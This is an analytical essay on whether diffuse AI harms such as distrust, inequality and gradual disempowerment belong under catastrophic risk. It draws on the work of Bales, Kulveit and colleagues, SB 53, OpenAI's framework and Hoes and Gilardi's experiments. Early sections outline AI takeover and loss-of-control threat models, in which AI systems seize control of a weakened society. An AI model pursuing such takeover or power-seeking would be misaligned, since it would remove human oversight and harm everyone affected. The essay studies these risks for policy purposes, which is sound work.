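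If the country needs both defences, the result reverses. Each harm alone takes away 36 points, or 72 in total, but together they take away only 56, because a country that has already lost one essential defence has less left to lose. So INTERACTION is most plausible where defences back each other up and AI damages several at once, and it doesn't follow merely from harms occurring together. Bales's four mechanisms roughly fit this description, since an exhausted government or a misinformed public is a problem in nearly every emergency.

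His third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. He describes three end points:

1. In extreme power concentration, dictatorships, monopolies or a few superpowers use AI to gain control and keep it for a very long time.
2. In systemic control loss, competition pushes everyone to hand decisions to AI systems, which pursue the narrow interests of particular groups or easily measured targets such as GDP. Any group that stops using them falls behind.
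3. In an AI takeover, systems that already run much of a disorganised society seize the rest. They would need less ability, and less appetite for power, than they would to overthrow a society in good order.

Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. Yet this possibility matters most for assessing catastrophic risk, because it requires neither a permanent dictatorship nor a loss of control to machines.

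The second and third claims are also in tension, because INTERACTION relies on governments growing weaker, while lasting dictatorship requires at least one government to grow very strong. Bales notices this and suggests that some states could weaken as others strengthen, or that coup leaders could take over a weak state and build a strong one. Both have happened, but each adds a step to the argument.

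Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits. For example, AI might help people who defend computer networks more than it helps attackers, and it might make governments more capable. He omits these possibilities because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong, and he compares his method to NASA's, which looks for plausible ways a mission could fail without trying to prove that it will. The comparison is fair for listing dangers. But engineers also estimate how often each part fails and which failures the backup systems will catch, and a model that omits the backups can't show how likely failure is.

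He concludes only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study, which is consistent with a very wide range of probabilities. If the starting assumptions and the three claims each have a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before, the whole argument has a chance of about 6%, which would be alarming. If each has a 10% chance, the whole argument has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Someone could call all four steps plausible in either case.

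### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh and Bales both describe societies that deteriorate, but the society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) might look as if it were thriving. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. If AI removes that need, voting and shopping may not be enough to keep these systems working in people's interests.

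Companies sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which automated companies come to trade mostly with one another because this is faster. The companies form a "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers and eventually harms them.

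States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Automating policing and surveillance would also remove the risk that officers refuse orders out of sympathy for the crowd.

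The argument about culture starts from the premise that ideas and customs, including harmful ones, can spread from person to person. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited its spread. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea no longer needs healthy human followers to survive.

Competition can cause this without a malfunction or a plot. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to automate its army worries about a rival that has automated its own.

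Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the three systems will keep one another in check. First, influence between systems can work against the public as easily as for it, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Second, the same incentives to replace people act on all three systems at once. Third, a remedy in one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on them.

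Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less say in where their society goes. In the absolute case, they can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count even the comfortable outcome as an enormous loss of human potential if people can never regain control. Many readers would hesitate to call that outcome a catastrophe in the same sense as a plague. It also fits badly with any definition based on events, since it may involve no event, whereas Kasirzadeh's collapse has a trigger.

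The most direct objection is to the economic argument, which the post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds "unconvincing as stated". The post accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they could still own shares in the companies that replaced them, and that well-designed AI advisers could invest for them. Kulveit and colleagues allow for income from capital and redistribution, but think people would still lose influence over decisions. They could add that savings protect people less when they can't go back to work after a government or a fraudster takes the money.

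The two sides disagree about whether formal owners would keep real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it, so a title can long outlast the power behind it. But people noticed British kings losing that power, because Parliament fought one in a civil war and had him beheaded, and another fled the country in a revolution. If AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see why the owners would give up control without a similar fight. The more likely danger would then be that a few owners keep all the control. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* favors an intermediate case, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, though it rates even that as "maybe" plausible.

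### Whether harm brings correction or more harm

All of these models contain loops in which one harm leads to another, which then adds to the first. Disinformation might damage the economy, for example, and the people who lose their jobs might become easier to deceive. Bales notes that such loops are most worrying when the extra harm in each round shrinks slowly or not at all.

Suppose a feedback loop does 10 units of harm in its first round, and each later round does *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*), which is 20 units when *r* is 0.5 and 100 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Now suppose *r* would be 1.1, but protests, new laws and better habits bring it down to 0.8. The total is then 50 units, five times the original harm but not a runaway collapse. The existence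 of a feedback loop therefore doesn't show that harm will run away. That depends on whether *r* stays below 1 once people respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would respond. In his view, both include only feedback that makes things worse and show people as onlookers while their society moves towards disaster. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rural workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

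Jedlička's charge is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's zigzag allows for recoveries, and she lists as an open problem how to tell when correction can no longer contain an escalating process. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and reply that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. But Jedlička is right that opposition does little to change the outcome in either account. Both give reasons why resistance might fail, but neither shows that it would.

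His historical examples don't prove his case either, because machine-breaking mostly had short-lived effects, and the looms and threshing machines stayed. Resistance can also do damage. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. He coins the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, perhaps before the breakthrough happens. If that break were violent, a diffuse harm would have led to an acute one, which is what the second camp fears, although by a different route.

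His stronger point is that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers differently, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. That makes a simultaneous worldwide slide less likely and lets some countries learn from others' mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that countries that hold back may lose wealth and power to those that don't. How far this applies depends on how much a country gives up by keeping people in charge, which nobody yet knows.

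Harm can also prompt correction without a revolt. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of an AI takeover. He doubts that this would help on balance, because the same crisis would leave society less able to act. Whether he is right probably depends on the order of events. A frightening accident may produce a good law if a country's institutions still work, but only accusations if it comes ten years into a political breakdown. Jedlička warns against survivorship bias. Today's societies have corrected their earlier mistakes, but this does not guarantee that they will correct the next one, especially if AI interferes with the means of correction.

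### From possible to probable

Kasirzadeh says the next step is to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data, but her own paper includes no simulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) comes somewhat closer, with small mathematical models of how AI affects a population's norms. They cover flattery by AI systems, the loss of variety in norms, and values that stay fixed after conditions suddenly change. Models like these can show which design choices matter and the direction of their effects, but they leave out the hospitals, banks and armies whose failure would amount to a collapse.

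To make the accumulative hypothesis probable, researchers would have to show that AI is making societies slower to recover from shocks, which they could look for before any collapse. Marten Scheffer and other ecologists have described how a system near a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. If the hypothesis is right, places where AI has done the most damage to trust or employment should take longer to recover from comparable cyberattacks, bank failures or epidemics. The test would be hard to run because such shocks are rare and no two are alike, but it could produce evidence for or against the hypothesis.

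Testing Bales's model requires evidence about how the harms he lists combine. Researchers could compare places that suffer two of these harms together with places that suffer only one, counting AI's benefits in both. If two harms together did no more damage than the sum of what each does alone, as in the example where a country needed both defences, his second claim would fail even if all the harms were real.

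*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties the loss of human influence both to growing dependence on AI systems and to the disappearance of practical ways to contest or replace them, so a case for gradual disempowerment needs evidence of both. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures of dependence, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular culture that people still create. The loss of practical ways to contest or replace AI is harder to observe, because nobody knows whether a country could take back a task from AI until it tries.

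Kulveit and colleagues' central causal claim, that institutions neglect people they don't need, can be tested now. Oil states offer some support, but Norway is a prominent exception, probably because it was already a democracy when it found its oil. Retired people also fit the claim poorly, since they do little paid work yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no country has yet had a population that its economy hardly needed.

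Reliance on chatbots is not a good substitute for such evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users from the structural disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and notes that deferring to an AI system isn't necessarily disempowering. A person who follows good medical advice from a chatbot may end up with more control over her life.

Later papers also disagree about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy as the primary mechanism, because each decision that bypasses officials erodes their ability to judge. The pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*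 (2025) starts with jobs and ends with people who can't afford to survive. These accounts predict different early signs, so it isn't yet clear what to monitor first, but evidence about which change comes first could help choose between them.

It is therefore too early to attach a probability to any of these models, though people have tried. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%, with most of that probability falling in the 2030s. The models give no basis for such a figure, or for ruling it out. For an assessor who wants to include diffuse harms today, the modest version that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen began with is more reliable, because it involves estimating one link at a time. For example, epidemiologists can at least try to estimate how many more people would die in a pandemic if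 a given share of the public stopped believing health advice.

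## The case for keeping catastrophic risk to severe, identifiable events

Many members of the third camp, which defends the narrow definition, have had to write rules that others must follow. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause deaths, injuries or property damage above a set level. Discussing the law on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener mentions discrimination by algorithms, rapid job losses and damage to mental health as further worries, separate from "the catastrophic risk that our legislation dealt with". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which supported the bill, told KQED that it covers "a particular subset of the risks".

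Leaving a harm out of the definition of catastrophic risk does not imply that it is minor. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes AI's potential implications for jobs, inequality and democracy as "profound", although the bill's definition excludes them.

Assessors use a definition of catastrophic risk to decide which harms to count, while legislatures and companies use it to decide who must do what about them. A harm can be worth counting even if it is a poor basis for assigning duties. For example, fire brigades don't treat lung cancer, but a count of the deaths caused by smoke should include it. Most of the five main arguments for the narrow definition are about assigning duties.

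### Testing a model before release

In their policies on catastrophic risk, AI companies promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and to add safeguards or hold the model back if they find any. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore tracks a risk only if testers can measure the ability behind it. OpenAI's evaluations for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help towards a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model.

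No pre-release test could show that a model will lower public trust in the news, because that effect depends on how many people use the model, what else they read and what competing models do. A tester can't reproduce any of that in a laboratory. OpenAI used to track persuasion risks but dropped them from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that they did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company still restricts political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, criticises the narrow approach but accepts part of this reasoning. Its comment *EU AI Act* (2024) describes persuasion as "too context-dependent to be meaningfully evaluated or mitigated at the model level".

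But a harm that is hard to measure may still be large, and OpenAI accepts this for nuclear weapons. Governments classify much of the relevant knowledge, so the company can't fully study whether its models would help someone build a bomb. It moved nuclear risks to a list of "research categories" and kept working on them, whereas persuasion is on neither of its lists. OpenAI could answer that a nuclear explosion is clearly severe enough to include, while nobody has shown that persuasion is. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about severity rather than testability.

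The difference in testability is also smaller than it looks. Experimenters can measure how often a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's mind, and the California committee cites a randomised trial that did so. The trial couldn't measure the effect on an electorate, but a biological evaluation doesn't measure the chance of an attack either. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, concedes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that risk estimates for advanced AI are more qualitative than those in established fields such as nuclear engineering. The gap between test and harm is still wider for persuasion, because one attacker may be enough to start a plague, while an electorate consists of millions of people who also hear the other side.

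Financial supervisors face a similar problem. They can't tell from a single loan that a whole country is borrowing too much, so they watch total credit. Under the Basel III rules, which banking regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, national authorities compare total credit with GDP and can make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast. A government could likewise track trust in news and tighten the rules for all AI developers when it fell. Its early decisions would be cruder, because it would lack the kind of long experience that supervisors have of how credit booms end. Still, pre-release testing is only one way to manage a risk. The difficulty of testing a model's effect on society is a good reason not to make its release depend on that effect, but it doesn't justify leaving the effect out of an assessment.

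### Tracing a harm to its cause

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and to include the incident's date, but a decline in trust has no date. Its cause is also harder to establish. Investigators of a cyberattack can search logs for what the model contributed, but to explain a decline in trust they would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time, including smartphones, party politics and the closure of local newspapers. Americans' trust in the news, for example, had already been falling for decades when ChatGPT appeared.

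The expert working group whose report shaped SB 53 told lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee cites this as the reason for the law's short list of dangers, which includes help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from human control. Inequality and distrust are much older than AI, so counting them would require estimating how much AI adds to them.

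Researchers have linked other slow harms to their causes. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill showed that smokers died of lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, even though nobody can show which cigarette caused a particular cancer. The working group whose report informed SB 53 cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking, as a reason to make AI developers disclose their risk assessments. Yet smoking kills people one at a time over decades, so a tobacco law with SB 53's single-incident clause would have covered none of those deaths.

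Courts can also cope with some uncertainty about who caused a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumours on DES, a drug that her mother had taken in pregnancy and that about 200 companies had made. She couldn't prove which company had made her mother's pills, so California's Supreme Court allowed her to claim from several manufacturers according to their market shares. But there was good evidence that DES could cause tumours, whereas for AI and public trust, the missing evidence is about whether the product did the harm at all. That evidence will also be harder to get than Doll and Hill's, because people who never use a chatbot still read what others wrote with one, so they aren't a clean comparison group.

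Of the five arguments, this comes closest to a reason for not counting a harm at all, because an assessor who can't distinguish AI's share of a trend from zero has no good number to enter. But the reason holds only until somebody finds the evidence, and supporters of the narrow definition apply it unevenly. The California committee notes that deepfakes and job displacement have already had real effects, while it calls large-scale harm by malicious actors and loss of control "less-established". It then quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, on the "evidence dilemma", in which early action on thin evidence may prove unnecessary but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. California chose to act early on weapons and loss of control.

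Defenders can fairly point to a press release from the California State Senate, in which Wiener's office quotes the working group's finding that evidence on both of those dangers had grown even between the March 2025 draft of its report and the final version. People also understand very well what a pathogen does once released. This justifies acting on less evidence about plagues than about distrust. But an assessor who leaves distrust out is in effect estimating it at zero, and nothing in the evidence supports that figure either. A wide range starting at zero would be more honest.

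### A duty that somebody can enforce

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), a reporter asked Alex Bores why the RAISE Act, a similar bill he co-wrote in the New York legislature, covered only extreme harm. Bores said he and his colleagues had other bills on deepfakes, data transparency and the workforce. He compared a comprehensive AI bill to "one economy bill" and feared that a single controversial bill would end up "missing the boat on many issues".

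California's experience supports keeping the definition narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener recalls that both supporters and opponents described that bill as much bigger than it was. To get SB 53 through, legislators gave up independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Trade groups still objected that "specific and substantial danger", a phrase in the law's whistleblower protections, was too subjective. A duty not to degrade the information environment would give companies far more to dispute. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* credits the law's standard for catastrophic risk with turning an abstract debate into a duty that regulators and courts can evaluate.

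A vague duty can also be too easy to meet. A developer required to report on trust, culture and fairness could fill hundreds of pages with statements of good intentions, and a regulator would struggle to identify a violation in them. Writing those pages would also leave staff less time to work on risks such as pathogens. OpenAI gives a version of this reason for setting its own threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, saying that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

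Dealing with each harm in its own bill works only if lawmakers pass the other bills, and Bores himself complains that they are trying to "graft on" rules for social media 10 to 20 years late. An organisation can also concentrate on the worst harms without ignoring lesser ones. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its safety framework in September 2025, and in April 2026 the company added further thresholds in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. A letter from Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, includes fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons in the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Fraud consists of many separate losses, so even a security body doesn't have to limit itself to single large events.

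Another of Wiener's laws, which requires large corporations to disclose their carbon emissions, is a better counterexample. The harm is as diffuse as that of traffic fumes, but the duty is clear because a company can measure its emissions in tonnes and publish the figure. American air-quality law also applies without a specific incident. The Environmental Protection Agency sets a maximum concentration for each of several common pollutants, and states have to plan how to stay below it.

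Harm to information and culture has no standard unit of measurement yet. Anyone proposing a legal duty to prevent it has to say what a developer should count. Until someone does, the argument from focus is a strong reason not to create the duty. That argument matters much less for a national risk assessment, where a rough estimate doesn't put anyone in breach of the law.

### No second try

The Frontier Model Forum wants special treatment for risks whose effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, because these typically give developers too little warning to react. OpenAI has a similar criterion. The reasoning is that a society can correct a slow harm as it develops but has to prevent a sudden one.

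The possibility of correcting slow harms is less reassuring the longer correction takes, because the damage continues every year until people notice the harm and stop it. In an invented example, a harm that costs $10 billion a year, goes unrecognised for ten years and takes another ten to fix would cost $200 billion in total, roughly the level OpenAI calls severe. Correction took almost a century for leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when some doctors already warned against it. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

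Some slow harms may never be corrected. Bores cites the working group's warning that governments have limited time to shape AI before practices become ingrained. The California committee also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who is better known for warning about extinction. He writes that widespread persuasive AI would "erode consensus reality", and with it people's ability to discuss how to reduce existential risks.

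Some of the disputed harms are easier to reverse than others. A government can tax and redistribute very unequal incomes years later, as long as it still answers to voters. But if a few companies or officials have escaped voters' control, there may be nobody left who can make them give up that power. The case for including concentrated power in the assessment is therefore stronger than the case for including concentrated income, even though one often leads to the other.

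OpenAI's framework requires a harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a slow harm without a remedy could qualify if it also passed the framework's four other tests. OpenAI already tracks the use of AI to speed up AI research, which is a process rather than an event. One sign that this risk has reached the highest threshold is that models improve five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The company fears that new risks would then appear faster than people could find and control them.

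Irreversibility doesn't fit the events in the narrow definition very well either. SB 53 covers a risk of just over fifty deaths. Those deaths can't be undone, but neither can deaths from air pollution, and societies recover every year from fires and transport accidents of that size. A definition based on irreversibility would exclude many single incidents and include a few slow harms. The argument is a good reason to ask whether people could reverse each harm, and the speed of a harm is only a rough guide to the answer.

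### Who decides what counts as harm

Nearly everyone agrees that a plague is bad, but people disagree, often bitterly, about whether a political message misleads or how large a share of a company's profits its workers deserve. The Frontier Model Forum observes that governments across jurisdictions generally acknowledge the extreme risks, whereas "cultural factors" may shape how people see other risks. If developers had a duty to prevent distortion of the information environment, a safety team that voters could not remove would have to decide which claims about immigration or abortion were distortions, and its decision might affect hundreds of millions of users.

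American free speech law raises a similar concern. Rozenshtein explains to Wiener that courts let the government compel commercial disclosures from a company if they are "factual and uncontroversial". A developer's test results on pathogens could plausibly meet that standard, but a statement about how its model affects democratic debate would be much easier to challenge. Wiener thinks the courts have gone too far in protecting corporate speech, but legislators still have to write laws that those courts will uphold.

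Kyle made a similar distinction within the British government. He told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the AI Security Institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of his department deal with.

One reply is that leaving a harm out is also a political choice. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports criticism of Kyle's decision from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. But Kyle was an elected politician, and Parliament could question him about the decision. The objection is stronger when companies choose which harms to leave out. Hugging Face complained in 2024 that the first draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI models leaned towards risks that a few large developers had chosen, defined and measured themselves. It also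 dismissed weapons risks as remote, which is less convincing now, but its complaint about who chooses the risks doesn't depend on that claim.

For example, OpenAI, not a legislature, decided that persuasion no longer belonged in the company's framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now address persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. That position is defensible if a regulator has taken up the issue, but otherwise it leaves nobody responsible. OpenAI also still has to make political judgements, because it bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and somebody at the company has to decide what counts as manipulation.

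A developer's safety team lacks the legitimacy to decide how seriously society should take diffuse harms, which is the best reason not to make it responsible for them. Elected bodies need estimates of these harms to make that decision, which is a reason for someone else to assess them. Some public agencies already make similar judgements. FEMA, the American disaster agency, includes extraordinary damage to "national morale" and government functions in its definition of a catastrophic incident.

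## The case for treating diffuse harms as important but not as catastrophic risk

The fourth camp agrees with the third that inequality, distrust and cultural loss don't belong under catastrophic risk. But its members think these harms deserve more attention than the catastrophes do, and they don't want policymakers to treat them as secondary to extinction risk.

Two groups that disagree about much else hold this position. Critics from AI ethics, a field that studies how AI systems affect people today, think that talk of catastrophe distracts the public and flatters AI companies. The other group, led by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to transform society but thinks that institutions will determine how quickly this happens.

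### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored harms already under way. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build products that profit a few, that synthetic media were endangering the information ecosystem, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

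Besides objecting to how attention is divided, they argue that calling a system a powerful mind makes it seem responsible for what it does, whereas "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They want laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them accountable for their products' outputs.

In The Intercept's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard applies the argument to more recent warnings from technology executives. She finds the timing suspicious because people of very different politics were starting to oppose data centres and cities were restricting AI in classrooms. But she also says such talk is "hardly new", and warnings that recur for years will often coincide with bad news for the industry.

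*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the academic version of the case. It argues that money and policy attention go to controlling a superintelligence that doesn't exist, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. It calls for governments to focus on job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

These critics contrast present harms with future ones, which is different from contrasting diffuse harms with acute ones. If a faulty program stops someone's welfare payments, the harm is present but not diffuse, because it has a date and a victim. A gradual loss of cultural variety is diffuse, but most of it may still lie ahead. So the distraction argument supports prioritizing a diffuse harm only to the extent that it is already happening.

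*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds most of them unsupported. For each supposed effect of discussing existential risk, it examines whether the effect is real, whether the discussion caused it, and whether it takes effort away from present harms. For example, critics say this discussion feeds hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the resulting race then made more people worry about extinction. The paper also points to California, where Governor Newsom signed laws against deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, the same month.

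One state's record shows that legislators can act on present harms during a prominent debate about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that debate. The companies' interest in a warning also doesn't establish whether the warning is true.

### What readers worry about

The claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 paid participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

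The experiment divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. The fourth group, the control, read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

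The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which should be negative if the distraction argument is right.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
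|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The adjustment to the p-values matters because the three studies had 69 registered hypotheses in total. If the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four of those tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, on average.

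The best evidence for distraction is the one negative result, from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment, and Study 3, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Study 3's estimate of +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's looks unlikely among Americans. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

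The comparison with the control group doesn't test whether coverage of extinction could distract readers by displacing other stories. Someone who reads five headlines about extinction in an experiment has read five more than the control group, but on a real front page an article about extinction takes the place of another story. A reader might care just as much as before about biased hiring software but hear less about it. A few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems, which is a more careful summary than the paper's title.

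### Budgets and legislation

The distraction argument could be right about institutions even if it is wrong about readers. People can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can spend each dollar only once, and a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings. Surveys of the public can't show what happens to budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still lists funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as open questions after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

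*Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks discussed in reports by US state committees on AI with those discussed in academic papers on human-computer interaction and related fields. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. AI pursuing its own goals came up in 48% of the papers but in none of the committee reports. This is some evidence that talk of a machine takeover has not dominated these committees' work. The reports are only a rough guide to what legislatures do, since a committee can discuss a problem at length without producing a law.

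The committees also paid little sustained attention to the devaluation of human cultural work. Talk of a machine takeover is unlikely to be the reason, because they ignored that too. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests three other explanations for the neglect of two similar harms, the loss of skills and addiction to AI products. Companies prioritize risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, and risks that affect their profits. They also find it easier to work on a threat they can identify than on a slow change in people's minds. The paper leaves the size of each influence to future research, but none of the three requires anyone to be thinking about extinction.

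Research funding is less well studied. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares work on the moral status of robots with work on algorithmic harm and finds similar numbers of publications but large differences in funding and policy influence. The paper states that this doesn't show one subject displacing the other, and robot rights are a different subject from catastrophic risk. A better test would follow individual funders over time to see whether their grants for work on bias or labour shrank when they began funding work on catastrophes, or whether the new money was additional.

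The British government narrowed the AI Security Institute's work by leaving out bias, but it kept fraud and child sexual abuse, so it did not abandon present harms to focus on extinction risk.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely much less on the distraction argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Both changed almost everything, but took decades to do so. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate stages, and different things limit the speed of each. For example, a hospital may need years to change its procedures around a model that took months to train.

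Narayanan and Kapoor then list large-scale harms they place below the catastrophic level, including inequality, concentration of power, erosion of social trust and pollution of the information ecosystem. They write that if AI is a normal technology, these harms are "far more important than the catastrophic ones", because they come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, when factories worked as their owners intended and still brought harsh working conditions and inequality. They relate these harms to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but doubt that they would end in an existential catastrophe.

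Their low ranking of catastrophes is most persuasive for loss of control, which they call a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. By contrast, they describe the risk from biological weapons as real.

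The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. An attacker can use a new capability at once, without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. For these risks, they rely instead on the claim that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

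If firms take decades to reorganise around AI, it will also displace workers slowly, and the essay cites average GDP growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that little has changed so far. That is good news about jobs, but it is awkward for the essay's own priorities because it makes AI's contribution to inequality look small for now. Slow adoption may not limit harm to the information environment in the same way, since anyone with a chatbot can publish a fake without waiting for a firm to reorganise.

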